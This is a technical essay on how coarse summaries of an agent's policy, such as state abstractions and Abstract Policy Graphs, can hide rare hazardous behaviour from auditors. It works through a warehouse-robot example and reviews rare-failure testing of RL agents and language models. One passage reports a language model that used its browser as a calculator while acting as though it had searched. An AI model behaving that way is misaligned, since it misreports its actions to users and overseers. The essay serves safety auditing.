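# How coarse should a summary of an agent's policy be?

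## Policies, summaries and the problem of rare behaviour

A policy summary is a short description, made for a person to read or watch, of how an artificial agent behaves across all the situations it can meet. Agents that learn by trial and error, and agents built on language models, can meet millions of situations, so a summary has to leave most of them out or group them together. The more distinctions it drops, the coarser it is. Researchers have summarised policies as graphs, lists of skills, video clips and pages of text, and each form has its own rule for how much detail to keep. The rule matters to anyone who must decide whether an agent is safe, because a short description can easily leave out a dangerous behaviour that appears once in 10,000 steps.

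### What a policy is

A robot that carries goods around a warehouse is an example of an agent. At every time step it is in some *state*, which covers everything it can react to, including its position and speed, its load, its battery level and whether a sensor detects a person ahead. It takes an *action*, such as driving on, braking or turning, then enters a new state and receives a *reward*, a number its designers use to score what just happened (a delivery earns points, a collision loses points). A *policy* is the rule that gives the robot's action in each state. It can be deterministic, written π(s) = a, or it can give the probability of each action, written π(a|s), so that in a certain state the robot brakes nine times out of ten. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) formalises this in the standard way as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set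 of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

The *value* of a state, V^π(s), is the total reward the robot can expect from there on if it follows policy π. The *Q-value*, Q^π(s, a), is the total it can expect if it takes action a first and then follows π. If the value at a junction is 40 and the Q-value of turning left into a blocked aisle is 31, that turn lowers the expected total reward by 9 points. Many learning methods estimate Q-values from experience. After each step, the method moves its estimate for the state and action just tried towards the reward received plus the best Q-value it expects in the next state (discounted a little because that reward lies in the future). If the robot has met a state three times, its estimates for that state therefore rest on three experiences,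 plus whatever a neural network carries over from similar-looking states.

### Why people need summaries

Nobody can read a policy state by state. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) lists reasons people still need to understand one. A buyer has to choose between competing agents, a surgeon works better with a robot whose behaviour is familiar, and someone has to decide how much autonomy an agent gets or approve its strategy before it starts work. That last person is the auditor, who uses a summary to judge whether an agent is safe enough for a given use.

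Even people experienced with the task need a summary. Amir and colleagues point out that an experienced driver has never met or even considered many of the situations a self-driving car may face, such as a tyre exploding on a nearby car. People also form incomplete mental models of machines and have trouble using them to predict what the machine will do. Amir and colleagues' position paper, which offers a programme more than a result, proposes showing people the agent's behaviour in a few well-chosen states. Formally, the summary is a set of k pairs, each made of a state and the action the agent takes there. The designer either fixes k in advance or looks for the smallest set that guarantees something, such as coverage of the state space. The first option guarantees only the summary's length, so if k is ten, a dangerous agent and a harmless one both get ten pairs.

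A policy can be shortened by choosing a few states or by applying a *state abstraction*, a function that assigns each detailed state to a group and ignores the differences within each group. Suppose the warehouse robot distinguishes 10,000 floor positions, 20 speeds, 100 battery levels, whether it is loaded, and whether a person is ahead, which makes 80 million states. A function that keeps only the warehouse zone (say there are 12) and whether the robot is loaded leaves 24 groups. Adding whether a person is ahead makes 48. Keeping only the exact floor position and whether the robot is loaded makes 20,000 groups, but an auditor still can't distinguish states with a person ahead from those without. The number of groups alone is therefore a poor guide to what an auditor can see.

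Amir and colleagues suggest finding good groups of states either by asking experts in the field which raw states a user would regard as the same, or by clustering states in which many different strategies choose the same action. The second method is risky because an action that is harmless in one state can be lethal in another.

Different kinds of summary can be coarse in different ways. Policy graphs, whose nodes are groups of states, get coarser as the number of groups falls. Descriptions in terms of *options*, which are skills that run for several steps, get coarser as the options run for longer, and clip summaries get coarser as they include fewer clips. Saulières classifies policy graphs as readable substitutes for a policy and reserves the term "policy summary" for selections of behaviour, but an auditor still has to ask how coarse either should be.

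### A robot with one rare hazard

The warehouse robot can serve as a test case. It is an illustration, with invented numbers. On one step in 10,000 the robot has a person ahead of it. This is its *hazard state*, a rarely visited state in which the policy does something dangerous, and its *visit frequency*, the share of time steps the robot spends there, is 0.0001. The robot comes in two faulty versions:

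- Variant A drives on as usual. It then has a 50% chance of a collision, which costs 100 units of reward.
- Variant B accelerates, though it moves slowly everywhere else.

Variant A takes the same action in the hazard state as on the steps before and after, so a list of its actions looks regular, and only the expected loss of 50 units distinguishes the state. Variant B takes an unusual action there. A summary that keeps different actions apart can therefore expose B but miss A, while one that keeps different values apart might catch A. Average performance doesn't help, because variant A's loss averaged over all steps is only 0.0001 × 50 = 0.005 units a step.

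### How many steps an auditor has to watch

Suppose an auditor watches n steps, drawn independently from the robot's working life. Each step misses a behaviour of frequency p with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For the hazard state, with p = 0.0001, this gives:

| Steps watched | Chance of missing the hazard state |
|---|---|
| 500 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
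| 20,000 | 14% |
| 30,000 | 5% |

For small p the formula is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so a 95% chance of at least one sighting takes roughly 3/p steps, which is 30,000 here. Conversely, an auditor who has watched 30,000 steps without incident can rule out, with 95% confidence, any behaviour more frequent than about one step in 10,000, but not rarer behaviour.

In practice, an auditor usually needs more steps than the table suggests. One who looks only for collisions will see variant A's fault half as often as the hazard state occurs, and so needs about 60,000 steps. Hazard states also tend to come in runs, because a person who is ahead on one step is probably still there on the next. If each encounter lasts ten steps, encounters begin on average only once in 100,000 steps, and a continuous recording of 30,000 steps misses them all about 74% of the time.

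### Rare failures in trained agents

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) showed that this arithmetic matters for real learned policies. The DeepMind team trained agents for two simulated tasks. In one, the agent drove a racing car, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. In the other, the agent had to keep a humanoid body standing, and failed if its head dropped below a set height. Each test episode began with a randomly chosen track shape for the car or initial pose for the humanoid. The researchers tested five agents for each task.

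The median humanoid agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a single fall, and the agent's entire training had taken fewer than that. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so one fall in 110,000 episodes can mean one in roughly 100 million steps, next to which the warehouse robot is an easy case. (An appendix to the paper puts the chance of seeing no failure in 2/p trials at more than 50%. That is a slip: the formula given there yields e^(−2), about 14%.)

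Instead of testing at random, the researchers trained a predictor of where failures are likely. A good agent fails too seldom to provide useful training data, so they used records from earlier stages of the same agent's training, when it still failed often. To look for a failure, they drew 10,000 random starting poses, ran the agent only from the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. The median number of episodes needed to find a failure dropped from 110,000 to 33. This shortened the search from three days to about six minutes, or a 61-fold reduction in time if the 70 minutes of training the predictor are included. On the driving task, the median fell from 1,000 episodes to 5.

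Finding one failure does not show how often the agent fails. To estimate that, the researchers used *importance sampling*, which runs the agent more often from dangerous starting conditions, then gives each failure less weight in proportion to how much the test over-represented it. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability took 15,000 episodes this way and 510,000 by random testing.

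Another of their experiments comes close to an auditor's job. They took 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in its training and tried to find the most reliable. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the test could not separate them. With guided testing, they found a version more than three times as robust. They could not simply have taken the last version, because reliability did not rise steadily over training.

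The researchers deliberately made their agents robust and tested the best versions of the humanoid because they wanted rare failures to study, so one in 110,000 should not be taken as an estimate of how often trained agents generally fail. Guided search also works only if the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures, which the researchers acknowledge is an assumption.

Later work by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *DreamTest*, bears on both. They re-ran three trained agents on test set-ups from their training logs and found much higher failure rates: 1.4% for a parking agent, 6.6% for a humanoid and 12.8% for a car that steers by camera. Even at 1.4%, 50 random tests of the parking agent found only 0.5 new failures on average. The researchers then trained a model to predict how an episode would unfold from a given set-up, and used it to choose tests. The best version of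 this search found 14.5 new failures in 50 tests. They also found that the training log didn't always match the finished agent's behaviour. Of 4,547 parking set-ups, 71 had failed in the log but passed with the finished agent, and 20 had passed in the log but failed with the finished agent.

### Estimating behaviour too rare to see

The same problem exists for language models, where the state is the text so far and the action is what the model writes next. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000 will almost certainly pass a test that makes the request once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting such rare failures. It defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even when every answer in the test was harmless, this probability distinguishes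 a request that is nearly safe from one that is very safe.

The forecast starts with the elicitation probability p of each of 100 to 1,000 test queries. It converts each p into a score, −log(−log p), and keeps the ten highest. Extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the forecast fits a line to those ten points and extends it. In an invented example, if the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000, the line predicts about one in 460 for the worst in 10,000 and one in 60 for the worst in 100,000.

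Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of cases. Across all their settings for the worst single query, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. Underestimates are the worse error for safety. The tests extrapolated to at most 1,000 times the size of the evaluation set, and the researchers assumed that users will send the same kind of queries as the testers did.

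The method also needs a tail that rises smoothly. Variant B of the warehouse robot doesn't have one, because it moves slowly everywhere except in the hazard state, so there are no milder cases to fit a line through.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behaviour is missed by checking only a model's most likely answer. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74.0% of them drew at least one harmful reply in 10,000 sampled answers. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. To reduce the sampling needed, the researchers altered the model's internal activity so that harmful answers became common, sampled from the altered model, and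 reweighted the results to recover the original probabilities. They could then estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. With 500 ordinary samples, an event that rare fails to appear 95% of the time, as the table above shows.

Developers face the same limits at a larger scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. They estimated that an audit of about 700,000 turns of live traffic could detect a new kind of misbehaviour if it occurred at a rate of at least about 0.003%. The 3/p rule would give 0.0004%. Their threshold is higher because they assumed that a new behaviour must occur ten times before an audit can reliably detect it, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once.

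Estimates could also be poor when data was plentiful. In one misbehaviour, the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. They add that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

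*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off behind all this work. Testing on ordinary inputs preserves the true frequency of a behaviour but finds too few cases when the behaviour is rare, while searching for bad inputs finds cases but does not measure how often they arise. Eshra and colleagues instead measure rare behaviour in stages. If one input in ten passes a first threshold of severity, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on, four stages can measure an event of one in 10,000 without anyone having to wait for it to occur by chance. The method requires a graded score of severity, and they warn that their figures refer to an artificial distribution of prompts and do not estimate frequency in real use.

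Nearly all these methods start from a failure that someone has already defined, such as a fall, a collision, or an answer that a judge model marks as harmful. But an auditor often reads a summary because no such definition exists yet.

### Three ways to lose a behaviour

Better sampling can repair only one of the three ways in which a summary loses a behaviour.

If the auditor's 500 steps contain no hazard state, no graph, clip or paragraph built from those steps can show how the agent behaves in one. The remedy is to sample more steps or to search specifically for hazard states.

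*Grouping hides the hazard state.* Suppose the auditor now has a million steps, about 100 of them in the hazard state, and groups them by warehouse zone. The zone where people walk has 100,000 steps, including all 100 hazard steps. For variant B, the entry for that zone is "moves slowly 99.9%, accelerates 0.1%", and a graph that prints only the most common action shows "moves slowly". For variant A, the entry is "drives on, 100%", with an average collision loss of 0.05 units a step. Collecting ten million steps would not change these percentages. The summary shows the hazard state separately only if the grouping separates steps with a person ahead from steps without one.

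*The display leaves it out.* Here the log contains the hazard steps, and they may even have their own group, but the summary has room for only ten examples. If the designer picks ten of the million steps at random, there is a 99.9% chance that none of them shows the hazard state. An auditor with access to the log could find the hazard steps by searching it, but only if someone had thought to look for people ahead.

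A rule for choosing examples can do much better than chance, depending on what the designer tells it to favour. In *Agent Strategy Summarization*, their first short statement of the problem, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018) suggest showing states where an action could lead to catastrophe, and propose using visit frequency so that a summary covers both common and rare states. The longer 2019 version still gives weight to states where a wrong action would have serious consequences, but proposes using visit frequency to help people understand the states they are more likely to encounter. The 2018 use of visit frequency would help to include a hazard that occurs on one step in 10,000, while the 2019 use would tend to leave it out.

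## Grouping states to preserve reward or to compress a policy

Most rules for merging states come from research on helping agents learn and plan faster. Some merge two states if an agent loses little reward by treating them alike. Others merge them if a shorter description can still reproduce what the agent does. An auditor can use either kind of rule, but the two treat rare hazards very differently.

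### Five criteria, from fine to coarse

One grouping is *finer* than another, and the other is *coarser*, if the second merges every pair of states that the first merges. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) uses this definition. In many pairs of groupings, neither is finer than the other. For example, the warehouse robot's grouping with 20,000 groups is not finer than the 48-group one that records whether a person is ahead, because each separates states that the other merges.

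Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, identified five criteria that do have an order (an MDP is a Markov decision process). Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis, sets them out and builds on them. Several rely on *optimal Q-values*, written Q*(s, a), which assume that the agent acts perfectly after its first action. The finest criterion comes first:

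| Two states may share a group if they have | What the group no longer shows |
|---|---|
| the same reward for each action, and the same chance of moving to each group | details that affect neither reward nor what happens next |
| the same Q-values under every policy | how the reward comes about |
| the same optimal Q-values | what an action is worth if mistakes follow it |
| the same best action, with the same value | how costly the other actions are |
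| the same best action | how much reward is at stake |

Any grouping that meets one criterion also meets those below it. (For the second row, this holds only if "every policy" means every policy that acts alike throughout a group. A policy that brakes in one state and accelerates in its twin gives them different Q-values even when the world works identically in both.)

The two coarsest criteria can discard information about the hazard. Grouping by best action, for example, puts the state where a person is ahead together with the state where the robot reaches a stop line, because braking is best in both. Yet the expected penalty for driving on is 50 units in the first state and perhaps 1 in the second.

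The first four criteria guarantee that an agent which plans with the groups still finds an optimal policy. The fifth does not guarantee this, even though taking the shared best action in each group would be optimal. Suppose a left turn leads to a place worth 40, a right turn leads to a place worth 5, and the best action in both places is to drive forward. The fifth criterion merges the two places, so a planner that uses only the groups can't distinguish the outcomes of the two turns.

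### How a group turns behaviour into an average

To plan with groups, an agent needs one reward and one set of transition probabilities for each group and action. The standard construction gives each detailed state s a weight w(s), with weights that add up to 1 inside each group, and averages:

R(g, a) = Σ w(s) R(s, a), summed over the states s in group g.

Transition probabilities follow the same pattern. Vereecken and colleagues give a small example of how merging states can cause errors. From state 1, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b. Action a then leads from 2a to state 3 with reward 0, and from 2b to state 4 with reward 1. If a grouping merges 2a and 2b, the result of action a in the merged state depends on which action the agent took from state 1, which the grouping does not record. With equal weights, the merged model gives a reward of 0.5, which the agent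 never receives.

The weights can be any numbers that add up to 1, and the choice matters a great deal for a rare state. In a group that contains only "open aisle" and "person ahead", with 0.1% of its visits in the second, weighting by visits gives driving on an average loss of 0.05 units, the same as in the zone where people walk. Equal weights give a loss of 25 units. Abel points out that visit-based weights also change whenever the policy does, so an average from last month's logs may be wrong for a retrained robot even if the warehouse is the same. Formal verification avoids choosing weights by keeping a lower and an upper bound on each probability.

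### How much reward a grouping can cost

In practice two states rarely have exactly equal Q-values. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore allow a grouping to merge states if their optimal Q-values differ by at most ε for every action. They prove that an agent which plans with the groups and then acts in the real environment loses at most

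2ε / (1 − γ)²

in total expected reward, from any starting state. The discount γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. A discount of 0.99 makes the agent look roughly 100 steps ahead.

The proof starts from the fact that averaging inside a group shifts a Q-value by at most ε. These shifts add up over later time steps, so the planner's Q-values are off by at most ε/(1 − γ). The planner may overrate one action and underrate another by that much, which makes its chosen action at most 2ε/(1 − γ) worse than the best. It can repeat this mistake at every time step, which brings in the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

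Abel's thesis gives the same bound with an extra factor, the largest possible reward, but the proof there leads to the formula without it. The factor makes no difference if rewards run from 0 to 1, as in the 2016 paper, but on any other scale it makes the bound depend on the unit of reward. The version above is correct and holds in any unit, as long as ε and the loss are both measured in that unit.

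With rewards from 0 to 1, the numbers are:

| Discount γ | Largest possible total reward | Bound on the loss | ε at which the bound becomes useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 200ε | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20,000ε | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,000,000ε | 0.0005 |

The bound is useless once it exceeds the most an agent could lose. For the warehouse robot with a discount of 0.99, merging states whose Q-values differ by 0.1 units could lose up to 2,000 units, as much as twenty collisions. To guarantee a loss no greater than that of one collision, ε must be at most 0.005 units. Real losses are usually far smaller, since the proof assumes that every error reduces the agent's reward at every step.

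The grouping is also somewhat arbitrary. If three states have Q-values of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 and ε is 1, the middle state can join either neighbour, but all three can't share a group. Rounding Q-values into fixed intervals removes the ambiguity, but Abel shows that it can increase the number of groups by a factor of up to 2 to the power of the number of actions.

### What the bound offers an auditor

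The bound holds in every state, however rarely the agent visits it, so a state can't be merged with another just because it is rare. Driving on has an optimal Q-value about 50 units lower when a person is ahead than in an open aisle. Any useful ε is far below 50, so this criterion puts the hazard state and the open aisle in separate groups. The auditor can then see that variant A drives on in the hazard state and variant B accelerates.

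The guarantee applies to an agent that plans with the groups, but the auditor is examining a different agent, whose policy already exists. Suppose two aisles are identical and equally far from everything that matters. The robot brakes for people in the left aisle but drives into them in the right one, which it seldom uses. The optimal Q-values are the same in both aisles because a perfect agent would brake in both. A planner therefore loses no reward by merging them, but the merged summary shows the robot braking for people 99% of the time. Even the finest criterion in the first table permits this merge. All five criteria describe the task and how well an agent could do in it, so two states can match on every criterion even if the audited policy behaves differently in them.

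The guarantee also covers only what the reward measures. If the designers reward deliveries but forget to penalise collisions, and a collision doesn't slow the robot down, the hazard state and the open aisle have identical optimal Q-values. They can then share a group even with ε set to zero, and the grouping still loses no reward.

The bound also does not extend to every agent that works with groups of states. Abel gives a chain of three states in which merging the first two causes a standard learning algorithm to get stuck. The algorithm tries its actions in a fixed rotation that never takes it out of the merged pair, so it learns that no action leads elsewhere. It then keeps receiving a reward of 0.001 a step, while the third state offers the maximum.

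### Groups that change during learning

Two papers from 2026 adjust the grouping while the agent learns. In *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning*, Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2026) maximise total reward minus a fixed penalty λ for each group. (CAPS, a method for drawing a policy as a graph, also penalises the graph's size.) They show that the values an agent computes with groups differ from the true optimal values by at most (spread + δ)/(1 − γ). The spread is the largest difference in optimal value between two states in the same group, and δ measures the loss from forcing all states in a group to share one action. δ matters here because two states can have the same value and still need different actions.

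The algorithm divides a map into squares and splits a square into four if the estimated gain is at least 3(1 − γ)λ, since a split adds three groups. It merges the four again if the gain falls below that threshold. In a maze of 256 cells, a penalty of 10 per group produced 34 groups, and a penalty of 5 produced 55. The higher penalty reduced the number of groups but led the agent to ignore two narrow corridors and take a worse route.

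What happened to the corridors could also happen to a rare hazard. The theorem is a worst-case bound, but the splitting rule relies on Q-values that the agent learns from its visits. If a hazard is present in 0.1% of the visits to a square, it barely changes that square's estimate, so the algorithm calculates little gain from splitting the square. Even if it did split the map there, that wouldn't separate "person ahead" from "nobody ahead", because both can occur in the same cell.

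*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) adjusts coarseness as the agent learns. It divides the error in the agent's values into error that more learning can remove and error caused by the grouping itself. The agent starts with a coarse grouping and moves to a finer one as soon as the learning error has shrunk to about the size of the grouping error, because further learning at the old level would bring little improvement. On small control benchmarks and a simulated computer network, this gave near-optimal performance with far fewer states and actions. The same logic would apply to a summary built from logs. An auditor would split a group once it had enough visits to tell the halves apart, and so would split rare states last.

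### Compressing a demonstrator's policy

For auditing, it is more natural to start from the policy that exists. One chapter of Abel's thesis does this for *apprenticeship learning*, in which one agent learns by watching another, the demonstrator. Abel asks how few groups the learner can use and still do about as well. The initial objective, which the learner should make as small as possible, is

number of groups + β × average reward lost relative to the demonstrator,

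where β sets how much performance matters compared with compression.

A summary that describes variant B to an auditor as always moving slowly describes a robot that hits fewer people and earns more reward than the real one. The objective counts this omission as an improvement because the "lost" reward is negative. Some summarised policies in Abel's own experiments also slightly outperform the demonstrator, but for the harmless reason that the demonstrator sometimes acts at random.

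The objective that Abel's algorithm minimises avoids this problem because it compares actions. It is

H + β × Σ ρ(s) D(s).

H is the *entropy* of the groups, −Σ ρ(g) ln ρ(g), where ρ(g) is how often the agent visits group g. It is the average length of the code needed to identify the agent's group when more common groups get shorter codes. D(s) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the demonstrator's action probabilities in state s and those listed for its group, which is the sum over actions Σ π(a|s) ln[π(a|s)/π(a|g)]. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in s, D(s) is −ln of the probability that the group's entry gives to that action. With natural logarithms, both terms are in *nats*. Abel uses bits, which multiplies both by the same constant.

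Abel tested this on a grid of four connected rooms in which an agent walks to a goal worth 1 point. With β at 0, all the states were in one group, and the resulting policy fell about 0.45 points short of the demonstrator. With β at 1, there were four groups, roughly one for each direction of movement, and the policy nearly matched the demonstrator. Higher values of β produced many more groups but did not improve performance.

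### The price of separating a rare state

Variant B of the warehouse robot, which accelerates only in the hazard state, makes a good test.

Suppose first that the summary has a single group, with the entry "moves slowly 99.99%, accelerates 0.01%". In the hazard state, the mismatch is −ln(0.0001) = 9.21 nats, which contributes 0.00092 nats when weighted by visit frequency. The mismatch on each of the other steps is 0.0001 nats, and because they make up nearly all the time, they add about 0.0001 nats. The total mismatch is 0.00102 nats, and the code length is zero because there is only one group to name.

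Giving the hazard state its own group reduces the mismatch to zero and raises the code length to −0.0001 ln(0.0001) − 0.9999 ln(0.9999), which is again 0.00102 nats.

The two sums are the same expression, so they are equal at any visit frequency. Merging incurs a penalty of 0.00102β and splitting a penalty of 0.00102, so splitting scores better on the objective whenever β is above 1. This holds whether the hazard occurs once in a hundred steps or once in a billion, because a rarer hazard reduces the penalty for the mismatch and the penalty for a separate group by the same proportion.

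That result depends on the robot being perfectly predictable. In the four-room test, Abel gave the demonstrator a 5% chance of acting at random, because the divergence becomes infinite if a group's entry rules out an action that the agent takes. If variant B also has a 5% chance of acting at random, and has only two actions to choose from, seeing it accelerate is less surprising. Merging then adds only about 0.00035 nats of mismatch, while the penalty for a separate group is unchanged, so β has to exceed 2.9 to justify keeping the hazard separate. Rarity again makes a separate group harder to justify, but the threshold rises slowly, reaching 4.3 for a hazard on one step in a million.

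The algorithm is another obstacle because it finds only a local minimum. It assigns each state to the group with the highest score, ln ρ(g) − β D(s), where ρ(g) is the group's visit frequency. An empty group has a visit frequency of zero, so its score is minus infinity. Once the hazard state joins the main group and leaves its own group empty, the algorithm cannot assign any state to that empty group again for any finite β.

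Counting groups changes the calculation much more. Entropy measures the length of a message, but someone who reads a graph has to look at every node, including those that the agent seldom visits. If each group costs 1, separating the hazard state still removes only 0.00102 nats of mismatch, so β has to exceed about 980. For a hazard on one step in a million, it has to exceed about 67,000. A designer who tunes β on ordinary behaviour will never get near such values, and the summary will merge the hazard. (Abel's proof that links the two objectives goes to the other extreme, because it does not count groups below a chosen visit frequency at all.)

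### Average against worst-case mismatch

A small average mismatch does not rule out a large one in a particular state, and it guarantees less about reward than Abel's thesis suggests. The thesis states that if the average mismatch between two policies is k nats, their average values differ by at most √(2k) times the largest possible value. This bound does not hold in general, because the proof does not account for how one different action affects every later state. Suppose a robot earns 1 point a step as long as it keeps moving, and a summary of its policy gives it a 1% chance of stopping for good on each step. The mismatch is 0.01 nats, so the formula allows a loss of at most 14%. With a discount of 0.999, however, the real robot is worth 1,000 points and the one described is worth about 90.

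A designer could instead cap the mismatch in the worst state. The options for variant B, when it acts without randomness, compare as follows:

| Rule | When it separates the hazard state |
|---|---|
| Average mismatch against code length | β above 1 |
| Average mismatch against number of groups | β above about 980 |
| Worst-case mismatch below a cap | cap below 9.2 nats |

Under the last rule, rarer hazards are easier for an auditor to detect. Merging a hazard that occurs on one step in a million would produce a mismatch of 13.8 nats, so an even looser cap would still expose it.

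The worst case, however, is much harder to measure than the average. Measuring it requires the policy's action probabilities in every state, and logs cover only the states the agent has visited. The largest mismatch estimated from logs may also be due to sampling error in a state the agent visited only a few times. Querying the policy directly solves both problems if someone can list the states to query.

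An option between the average and the worst case is to weight states differently. *Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2022) compares whole policies by their actions, their effects on the environment or the value they achieve, and averages the differences over whatever distribution of states the user cares about. If an auditor gives states with a person ahead half the weight, the average mismatch of the merged summary rises from 0.001 to 4.6 nats. Zhang and colleagues note that one can't tell from the actions alone which states deserve the weight. They also found that none of the three comparisons was best for every purpose.

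Variant A shows why, because it takes its usual action in the hazard state, so merging that state with ordinary ones produces no mismatch, on average or in the worst case. A version of variant B that also accelerates on empty straights would go undetected too. Two groups, one for "accelerates" and one for "moves slowly", would reproduce its actions perfectly, but the state with a person ahead would be grouped with the empty straights. To detect both variants, a grouping would have to require that states share the same action and have similar Q-values under the policy being audited, with a reward that counts collisions.

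## Abstract Policy Graphs: splitting groups until a threshold is met

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, came close to a grouping that could detect both variants. Their algorithm separates states first by the action the policy takes, then by their value under that policy. In the resulting *Abstract Policy Graph*, each node is a group of states in which the agent takes the same action, and each edge gives the probability of moving from one group to another. The algorithm stops splitting groups at a threshold, ε, which sets how coarse the graph is.

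### From a log of steps to a graph

The algorithm needs a deterministic policy, its value function (which most learning methods produce anyway) and a log of transitions. Each transition records a state, the action taken and the next state. The algorithm also needs yes/no features of each state, such as "loaded" or "person ahead". A designer can write these just for the graph, while the policy and the value function go on using the original description of the state. The steps are:

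1. Discard every transition in which the current policy would have acted differently, because a log from training also contains the actions of earlier versions of the agent. Sort the rest into one group per action.
2. Compute the importance of each feature in each group.
3. Find the highest importance in any group, and split that group in two by that feature.
4. Compute the importances in the two new groups, and go back to step 3 until no importance exceeds ε.
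5. Estimate the edges. If 300 of the 1,000 transitions in one group lead to a state in another, the edge between them has a probability of 0.3. Transitions that finish the task lead to a special end node.

The importance of a yes/no feature in a group is

I = (q₀ − q₁) √(p₀ p₁).

Here p₁ is the share of the group's transitions in which the feature is present, and q₁ is the average value of those transitions. The quantities p₀ and q₀ are the same measures for transitions in which the feature is absent. The algorithm ignores the sign of the result.

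Suppose the warehouse robot's "drives on" group has 1,000 transitions. The robot is loaded in half of them, and those have an average value 6 units higher than the rest, so the importance of "loaded" is 6 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 3. Its battery is low in a tenth of the 1,000, with an average value 5 units lower, so the importance of "low battery" is 5 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 1.5. If ε is 4, the group stays whole. If ε is 2, the algorithm splits it by "loaded" and stops. If ε is 1, the algorithm also splits both halves by "low battery", which makes four groups (assuming a low battery is equally common in each half and lowers the average value equally).

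Lowering the threshold ε only adds splits to those already made. An auditor can therefore run the algorithm once with a very low ε and get the graph for every higher value from that run. This takes little computation, because the running time grows in proportion to the number of transitions and at worst with the square of the number of features.

### What the threshold guarantees

Topin and Veloso took the importance formula from *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* (Zien, Krämer and colleagues, 2009), which proposes a way to find which features matter to any trained model. That paper defines a feature's importance as the standard deviation of the model's average output as the feature varies. For a yes/no feature, the average output is q₀ with probability p₀ and q₁ with probability p₁. Its variance is p₀p₁(q₀ − q₁)², and the square root of that is the formula above.

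The importance formula multiplies the expected change in value when the feature switches, q₀ − q₁, by √(p₀p₁), which is never more than a half. Zien and colleagues correctly describe the result as the change over one standard deviation of the feature. Topin and Veloso interpret it as the full expected change when the feature switches from no to yes, and conclude that once every importance is below ε, no switch should change the value by more than ε. That bound is too low, because with ε at 1, a group can contain a difference of 2 units if the feature is present half the time, and a much larger one if the feature is rare.

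As a guideline, Topin and Veloso set ε to the smallest gap in Q-value between the best action and the second-best. In their test environment, where each step subtracts 1 point, this gave ε = 1. The coarseness of the graph therefore depends on the least important decision in the task. If the warehouse robot ever has to choose between two equally fast aisles, the smallest gap is zero, and the algorithm will split on any feature that changes the average value at all. An auditor would do better to choose ε based on the harm that must be visible in the graph.

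### When variant A's hazard gets its own node

Variant A drives on when a person is ahead, so the sort by action leaves its hazard state among the ordinary "drives on" steps. Suppose the robot drives on nearly all the time, so that a person is ahead in one in 10,000 of the group's transitions. The value there is 50 units lower. The importance of "person ahead" is then

50 × √(0.0001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.5.

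With ε at 1, the hazard stays merged. The result for other frequencies is:

| Share of the group with a person ahead | Importance if the loss is 50 | Largest loss that stays merged at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 25 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6 | 32 |
| 1 in 2,500 | 1.0 | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 1,000 |

So the algorithm would split off the hazard if it made up more than about one in 2,500 of the group's transitions, or if the expected loss were just over 100 units instead of 50. Even if a collision were certain, with a loss of exactly 100, the hazard would have an importance of 0.99995 and stay merged.

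This still gives rare hazards more weight than an average would. A hazard's contribution to average loss falls in proportion to its frequency. Its importance falls only with the square root of its frequency, so a hazard that is 100 times rarer keeps a tenth of its importance.

The auditor could also lower ε below 0.5. A common feature would then cause a split whenever it changed the average value by more than 1 unit, instead of 2. Exposing a one-in-a-million loss of 50 would require an ε below 0.05. Common features would then cause splits over differences of a tenth of a unit, and the graph would probably have far too many nodes to read.

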